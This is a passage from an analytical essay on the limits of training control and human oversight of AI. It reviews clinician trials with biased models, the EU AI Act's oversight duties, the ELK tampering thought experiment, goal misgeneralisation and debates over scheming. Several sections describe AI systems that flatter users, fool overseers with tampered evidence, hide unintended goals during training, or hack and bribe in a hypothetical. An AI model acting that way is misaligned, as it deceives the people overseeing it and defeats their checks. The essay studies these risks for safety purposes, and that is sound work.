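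Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested that assumption with seven versions of the method in 602 runs. They used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately gave each one of four flaws before the training. Cheating on tasks became less common in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Sycophancy, defined here as confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, became less common in 25% of runs and usually grew worse. Use of a planted cue in restaurant reviews became less common in 50%.

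The researchers suggest that consistency training removes varied behaviour and strengthens consistent behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praising and agreeing with the user, while the cheating took many forms. A shortcut can also be consistent, so it is unsurprising that agreement did not remove the planted cue.

A control experiment complicates this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had generated for each question, without comparing or selecting answers. This also reduced cheating and emergent misalignment in most runs, but did not increase sycophancy on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from retraining on the model's own answers, and selecting among them may cause the increase in sycophancy.

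Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. The experiment also began with models that were already sycophantic. Earlier studies had succeeded with similar methods on ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions were mostly sound and so worth making consistent. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model they have cannot predict which result they will get.

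### Teaching reasons instead of cases

The designer's largest problem is behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases much like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits of the model's behaviour.

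Training on material that looked less like the test worked better. In one version, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on the test's fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the test required it to act rather than advise. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

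The persona account offers an explanation. Training examples that closely resemble the test are equally consistent with a model that has good values and one that has only learned how to answer that kind of question. Reasoned advice on many different subjects is harder to produce without something closer to the intended values. But this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and nobody has shown that it can predict which kinds of training material will generalize.

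Anthropic's later assessment is less hopeful. In the December 2026 update on its interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, where some training carried over and some did not. The training that did not carry over was the kind a developer would naturally try first. It also produced a better score on the test it was built for, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have had no reason to try anything else.

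## People as overseers of trained systems

Most methods for removing a shortcut work only if the designer already suspects it, so organisations often use models without knowing what function the models have learned. Many organisations rely on a person to check the outputs. This person must recognise wrong answers and be willing to reject them, but doesn't have to understand the model. Most of the trials described here tested clinicians.

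### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues ran a randomised study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from short case descriptions and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. In six further cases they also saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

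| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval also includes a recovery of more than half the lost accuracy, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. The maps plainly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet the clinicians mostly didn't act on this evidence of a shortcut.

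On these figures, clinicians with heat maps would gain overall unless the model was biased in more than about a third of cases. An average improvement can therefore hide a large loss for the patients on whom a shortcut fails.

Explanations in words have a similar weakness. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would lower average accuracy in any group of patients for whom the AI was right less than 44% of the time.

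Experience helps people catch a system's errors, though perhaps not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The right suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair, so the gap may overstate the harm from wrong ones.

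### Learning that a model is wrong

An overseer who accepts a few bad answers might still learn from the results that the model is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and immediately saw whether each one recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery.

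In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
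| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. They also thought the useless drug worked, but people often overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed to this mistake.

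Physicians who followed the labels also saw less evidence against them. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw how only about three fared without the drug. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and a doctor who assumed it had been would have had some reason to trust it more than a few dozen cases. Vinas and colleagues urge caution about applying the results to real clinics, where doctors know much more about each patient.

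*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI became less accurate over time. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but during the experiment it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

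The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since there were only two answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, they must have rejected its advice 58% of the time. This is much better than accepting all of it, but worse than they would have done without the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

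Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a step designers often recommend to keep people thinking independently. It didn't help, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their unaided first answers fell, although those answers had not become less accurate. The paper tentatively suggests that the participants doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI.

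### Trials in which overseers did better

Experienced doctors resisted bad advice from an AI in a trial that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

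Xu and colleagues also found that people deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which is hard to reconcile with the heart-sound study. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on their results, so the use of students in the heart-sound study probably doesn't explain the difference. The tasks also differed, and working with a gradually failing AI may require a different skill from working with one that is sometimes wrong.

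Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 difficult cases to 101 American radiologists. Those who received a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4, now an old model, scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. They followed its wrong diagnoses only 30% of the time. Radiologists who instead received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

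Part of the benefit came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it simply answered. The step-by-step explanations therefore supported a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, too few to estimate reliably how often radiologists catch errors. In cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage.

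An overseer improves on a model's accuracy only by rejecting its wrong answers and keeping its right ones, so rejecting more answers does not always help. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right in 90% of cases and the participants in only 81%, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

People also make some of the same mistakes as a model without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it. Physicians who never saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. Counting every shared error as blind trust would therefore overstate how common such trust is, but an overseer who tends to err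 on the same cases as the model is a weaker safeguard.

### Why spot checks miss a shortcut

Even a perfect reviewer can miss a shortcut by checking too few of the relevant cases. Suppose a model is 97% accurate except in the 2% of cases where a cue reverses, where it is only 10% accurate. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.953.

A reviewer who checks 200 random cases should expect about four reversed ones, of which the model gets three or four wrong. The model also makes about six ordinary errors in the other 196. The reviewer therefore finds nine or ten mistakes and has no obvious reason to separate them into two kinds. The total isn't alarming either, because a model that was 97% accurate on every kind of case would make ten or more errors in about 8% of such reviews.

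The reviewer also has to recognise the errors. A reviewer who caught only 58% of them, as people did in the last block of the heart-sound study, would notice about two of the errors caused by the cue.

Choosing which cases to review makes a large difference. Suppose all the reversed cases come from one scanner, which produces 10% of the images. The table shows what a perfect reviewer would expect to find in 200 cases chosen in each of three ways.

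| Cases reviewed | Reversed cases | Errors from the cue | Ordinary errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 95.3% |
| From that scanner | 40 | 36 | 4.8 | 79.6% |
| Only reversed cases | 200 | 180 | 0 | 10% |

If the reviewer tested only reversed cases, ten would be enough. The model would get about nine wrong, whereas a model that was 97% accurate on them would get three or more wrong only about 0.3% of the time. A vague suspicion about the scanner would also be enough. But a reviewer who suspected that the model relied on patients' age, when the cue was unrelated to age, would find about 95% accuracy in every age group and might conclude that the model had no problem.

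People can sometimes find a problem they didn't suspect by collecting a model's errors and looking for what they have in common. In 10,000 cases this model makes about 474 errors, and 180 of them, or 38%, come from the 2% of cases where the cue reverses. Finding the pattern requires a reliable record of the right answers and a shared feature that the person can see or that the database contains.

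### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

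- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police, migration, border control and asylum.

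The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the developer must tell the organisation that uses the system. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also give its performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". A reviewer could use this information to choose which cases to sample. It is much less useful for catching a shortcut that the developer hasn't discovered, because the instructions can't describe it.

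The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older model for years without these duties applying. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

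The same regulation weakened organisations' general duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff understand AI well enough to taking measures to support that understanding.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a human reviewer gives a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer.

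Working conditions also make oversight harder. As Hindi reports in *Green* (2025), Green has pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Participants in most of the trials above knew they were in a study and had time to think, so overseers may do worse in ordinary work.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm. He accepts that better training and design can improve human oversight somewhat.

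The evidence supports Green's first point well for errors that look plausible. Telling overseers to be aware of automation bias does not enable them to spot such errors, and Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether a particular system's overseers can. Such testing matters because the trials' results differ so much that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will perform like those in Xu's trial rather than those in Schlicker's.

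But there is still a good case for the legal duties. In the heart-sound study, people rejected more than half of the answers from an AI that was always wrong, and they could not have done so without the authority to overrule it. A doctor may also know things about a patient that the model doesn't. A stop button remains useful even if someone other than the doctor discovers the fault. The Act also doesn't rely on oversight alone, since Article 14 presents it as a way to deal with risks that remain after developers have met the other requirements. Green's criticism applies most strongly to an organisation that treats the reviewer as its main protection.

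### Checks that an institution can make

Spot checks are more informative for organisations than for individual reviewers, because an organisation can choose which cases to examine and combine many people's results. For example, the 105 physicians in the first drug experiment together treated about 2,800 "highly sensitive" patients and 1,750 "less sensitive" ones. A table of their pooled results would have shown almost the same recovery rate in both groups, without anyone needing better judgement.

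The evidence most strongly supports local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it. The sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases, which no doctor could have discovered from a single alert. A local test shows how well the model works at that hospital, even if no one knows which features it uses. But it can miss a shortcut that works on the hospital's current patients.

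Subgroup tests deal with part of that problem by measuring accuracy separately for each scanner, clinic or type of patient. Regulation 2026/1744 makes some of these tests easier. It extends an existing permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, letting them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. When a test covers many small groups, accuracy will be low in some of them by chance, so a poor result needs checking on new cases.

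Monitoring a system after release can detect changes that no earlier test could have included. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to track changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients. A hospital can track the mix of patients without knowing the right diagnoses, so it may get a warning before errors accumulate. This argument is reasonable, but their experiment tested individual doctors, not a monitoring system.

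Hospitals can also monitor the overseers. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the AI led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared the diagnoses 13 clinicians made alone on 100 images with those they made on the same images three months later with AI predictions. Without a record of the first decision, a hospital can see that its doctors usually agree with the model, but not whether both are right or the doctors have stopped checking.

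Each of these methods depends on eventually finding out the right answer, and following the model's advice can prevent that. If doctors never give a drug to patients whom a model classifies as insensitive to it, monitoring cannot show whether the drug would have helped them. The hospital would need records from before it adopted the model, or a trial in which some of those patients receive the drug.

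## From limited control to the oversight of very capable AI

A hospital can usually find out eventually whether a patient had sepsis, but people who use a very capable AI system for work they cannot do themselves may have no such answer to check its output against. One common argument for worrying about such systems starts from the limits on designers' control and goes roughly as follows.

1. Training shapes a model's behaviour only in situations where a person or an automatic test can check its outputs.
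2. Several different functions behave equally well in those situations.
3. Some of these functions behave harmfully where nobody can check.
4. More capable systems will act more often in situations beyond what people can check.
5. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour later.

The count of fitting functions and the experiments with retrained copies strongly support the claim that several functions fit the training data. The claim that some of them are harmful is also easy to accept, because it requires only that such functions exist. But the conclusion also depends on how likely training is to return one of them. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that training will return the intended function rather than a harmful one that behaves identically wherever people check. Both functions pass every test, so the odds are still 99 to 1 after a thousand tests, and the same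 would be true of any other starting odds. Tests eliminate the functions that fail them, but the odds between two functions that always pass depend on the inductive bias of the training method. Most of the disagreement about the argument is about those odds.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, states the worry about existential risk ("x-risk"), such as human extinction, in terms of goals before criticising it. Even if people agreed on acceptable goals, she writes, "giving a powerful AI system any specific goals appears to be hard". Nobody knows a procedure for doing it, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that trained systems will generally end up with goals other than the ones their designers trained them on.

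### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give an especially clear example for supervised learning. They imagine a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many devices. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them.

1. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
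2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search program looks for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

Some sequences of actions might score well because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent this tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but only for cases simple enough for them to be sure.

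At least two functions would fit those answers. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position in that record and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
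|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after taping a photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | diamond | yes (wrong) | no | yes |

The owner can include the first three situations in the training data, but the two reporters have exactly the same loss on them. Mistakes in the labels make things worse by leading training to favour the human simulator. If 20 of 10,000 training cases fooled the people who labelled them, the direct translator would have 20 answers marked wrong and the simulator would have none.

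A designer who knows the cue behind an ordinary shortcut can add examples in which that cue is misleading, but this works only partly here. Experimenters could tamper with the camera and label the footage truthfully. That would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a person who knows what the experimenters know, and such a reporter would fail on any tampering too clever for the experimenters. Extra cameras have a similar limit. Christiano and colleagues also object that an owner is in an unnecessarily dangerous position if they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

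The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. One idea in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers can differ and still be wrong.

This is a thought experiment in which Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. To simplify, they assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a network of probabilities. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to use it. They do not know which reporter gradient descent would find. The example shows that labels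 from people cannot determine this, but it does not show how likely each reporter is.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied systems that take actions as well as give answers. In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal, even though its training feedback was correct.

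In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then gave it a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and scored far worse than random movement would have, although its inputs included the negative rewards. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a less harmful failure because the agent no longer did anything effectively.

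Their examples come from several kinds of training.

| Task | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behaviour | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured spheres | visit them in the right order | follow the partner | reinforcement learning |
| Apples and monsters | gather apples, and shields only while monsters are about | keep gathering shields after the monsters have gone | reinforcement learning |
| Chopping trees | leave enough trees to regrow | chop as fast as possible | reinforcement learning |
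| CoinRun, a video game | reach the coin | reach the end of the level | reinforcement learning |
| Sums with unknown values | ask only for missing values | always ask at least one question | pretrained language model with ten examples in its prompt |
| Photographs of skin lesions | detect tumours | detect rulers | supervised learning |
| InstructGPT, a chatbot | be helpful, truthful and harmless | be informative even when this is harmful | fine-tuning on human preferences |

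In the sums, every example in the prompt had exactly two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has none, the model produced the question "What's 6?" The chatbot that gave advice on stealing from a shop is only a possible case. Its developers had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the feedback itself may have been faulty.

The skin-lesion classifier counts as having a goal only because the definition is broad. Shah, Varma and colleagues require that the behaviour can be *viewed* as pursuing a goal, without any representation of the goal inside the model. A toy example in the same paper comes closer to joining supervised learning to action. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book her flights. It gives each flight a score,

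score = *a* × cost + *b* × stops + *c* × night,

where *night* is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it searches for weights that predict what she chose. Alice's real preferences correspond to the weights (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The weights (1, −5, 2) fit her choices equally well. The first three rows show one of her past choices, and the last two a new choice made up for illustration.

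| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, chosen by Alice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice took the only non-stop flight, and both sets of weights predict this. For the new trip, the assistant books the expensive night flight, the one she would like least.

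Shah, Varma and colleagues extend the idea to a very capable system that has an unintended goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. During training, it would act exactly like a system with the intended goal. They also describe a hypothetical programming assistant that hacks banks so it can bribe people into accepting its code. They call this story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They deliberately designed many of their real examples to fail, so those examples are weak evidence of how often systems learn unintended goals in practice.

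Some of these failures were also easy to correct. An agent trained on CoinRun levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth later found coins wherever they were placed. But the experimenters knew that the coin's position was the problem.

### Learning values the way networks learn faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that human values are fragile. If a single component, such as boredom, were left out, the best future by the remaining values might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though nobody had to write down what a face is. A person listing values from memory may forget a component, but a network that learns from many examples makes different kinds of mistakes.

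She adds that people's values differ, so an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than a stranger with power. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

Critics answer that a face generator only has to produce pictures like its examples, while people will want very capable systems to find plans better than any they have seen. If someone searched for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result would probably not look human. Defenders of the analogy reply that a face generator's most typical output is an ordinary face, and that an agent doesn't need to search for whatever its own detector scores highest.

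A more serious difficulty is that people recognise faces almost perfectly, and can see when a nose is missing, but are much worse at recognising good outcomes. A model that had learned "looks good to people" instead of "is good" would make no visible mistakes until an outcome looked good but wasn't, as happens in the vault. Its values would be very close to the intended ones on average but badly wrong in particular cases. Ordinary training produced this pattern on Waterbirds, where high average accuracy hid many errors in the worst group. The analogy is therefore a good reply to the claim that designers must write values down before a machine can learn them, but it gives little reassurance about cases that people cannot judge.

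### What counting can and cannot show

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has examined the possibility of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so if nothing else favours either, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

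Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all the functions that fit the examples are useless on other pairs. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks succeed. Networks can also learn functions that are useless on new data, although ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and the weights of these networks were usually close to those of networks that did well. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise by itself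 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Commenters on the essay replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simple functions, which training favours. A weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But it may still favour unintended goals, because the intended goal may not be the simplest. One commenter added that if a system can scheme, every goal is compatible with good behaviour in training.

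The parallel does have this gap. Researchers know that networks learn addition because they have tested them on new sums. A schemer would also pass such a test, so success on held-out data is much weaker evidence against scheming than against memorisation. CoinRun provides some evidence on the other side. According to another commenter, the original experimenters corrected the agent's goal by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes, although a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

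*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the underlying problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle starts with an equal-sided triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The task is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

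The essay's author accepts in the comments that counting provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how developers train systems. The comments also include a comparison with biology. Very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, but it is not hard to create a process that selects for legs.

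Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone cannot give the odds. Their own figure of 0.1% is only slightly better supported, because it depends on how training selects among *goals*, which nobody has measured. They briefly give some reasons for it, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. This argument is reasonable, but emergent misalignment is a reason to be wary of using general principles to predict what training will favour.

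### Learning from data and learning from experience

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, argue that most learning methods in use cannot produce the kind of misalignment people fear. They call misalignment *strategic* if the system changes the world as part of maximising its reward during learning. For example, self-driving cars might learn on real roads from a reward for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the legal speed. To maximise that reward, they might all stop one day so that their passengers get out, then lock their doors and drive off at exactly the speed limit, with nobody on board to interfere.

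They prove that learning from data, which includes supervised learning, is not strategic. The training examples come from a fixed source, and the learner's choice of function does not affect which examples arrive next. The learner therefore cannot raise its score by changing the world, as the cars did.

The theorem is correct and describes a real difference, since a network in training cannot make X-rays easier to classify by changing the patients. But it covers much less than the paper's word "safe" suggests. The imaginary checker in the proof looks at the inputs and the correct answers but never at the model's outputs, so it would approve any model, including one that writes sabotaged code. By definition, harm after release counts as a side effect or misuse. In this sense, the human simulator in the vault is as safe as the direct translator.

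Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn about training a product on data, releasing it and then improving it through reinforcement learning in the real world. Today's chatbots also combine training on data with reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning doesn't have to involve live users.

The paper offers a test for reinforcement learning inside a simulator. If people examine ln(1/ν)/δ random runs and find nothing wrong with any of them, they can have at least 1 − ν confidence that no more than a share δ of all runs is bad. For example, finding nothing wrong in 300 runs gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of all runs are acceptable. The test depends on people being able to recognise a bad run. The paper gives the counterexample of a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually making them less intelligent, which a person reading the conversations might never notice.

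### Imitating people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the narrower claim that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then allow everyone to die. An advanced system should imitate people well, so it would be unlikely to do both.

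Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments to the contrary. One is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might calculate that taking control of humanity would best achieve its goals. They reply that producing a plan within a calculation is different from carrying it out, and that an imitator needs only human planning, which is "a bit lazy" and far from optimal.

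Another argument is that further training should remove a hidden schemer from inside an imitator. To do well in training, the imitator must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and the schemer can help only by approving that part's answer every time. A component that always outputs "yes" would do this just as well, so the schemer's more complicated abilities do nothing to reduce the loss. Cohen and Hutter say the argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on the architecture, and some networks use the same weights for several purposes.

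The evidence on shortcuts does not refute the claim that an AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. An imitator that relies on the wrong cue will make mistakes, but a mistake is very unlikely to amount to a competent plan for taking over the world. The claim is limited to extinction, though. People do plenty of lesser harm, and a good imitator of a dishonest programmer would write dishonest code. A system running as a million fast copies would also be in a position no person has ever been in, so it would have no examples of how people behave there to learn from.

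A safe imitator may still be a poor overseer. The human simulator in the vault example reports that the stolen diamond is safe because it perfectly imitates human answers. The defence also does not cover the strongest current systems, whose developers add reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners a serious danger and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

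### From wrong cues to wrong goals

A classifier that detects rulers instead of tumours gives wrong answers when the ruler is missing, but it takes no action to add rulers to photographs. A system that threatened people's control would need an aim that stays fairly stable across situations, the ability to plan for it, and probably some reason to hide it. The classifier evidence supports the claim that feedback does not determine what a model learns, but it does not show that a model will learn such an aim.

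Grace describes how a system could be useful without having a goal. A household robot might keep a house tidy by running on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would have no tendency to look for strange new ways of getting a tidy house, and its mistakes would be more like a classifier's. It is uncertain whether more capable systems will stay like this, because customers also want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective.

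The reinforcement learning agents skilfully pursue a wrong goal, which is closer to the feared case, but they do so in small simulated worlds. The hidden objective in the auditing game was broader, but researchers had planted it. Emergent misalignment appeared without anyone training for it directly, but mostly as bad answers to questions rather than steady pursuit of a goal.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who expect AI trained by anything like current methods to have preferences very different from people's, offer no theory that data could refute. This objection has some force against any argument about situations that people cannot check, but experiments could test parts of the problem. Researchers could train a reporter on answers from people who see only some of the evidence, then use the rest of the evidence to find out whether it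 reports the truth or those people's beliefs. Shah, Varma and colleagues propose measuring how often a model pursues a wrong goal when a feature that never varied in training changes, and whether this becomes more or less common as models grow. With such measurements, researchers could estimate how likely these failures are, at least for systems that behave the same way in tests as in use.
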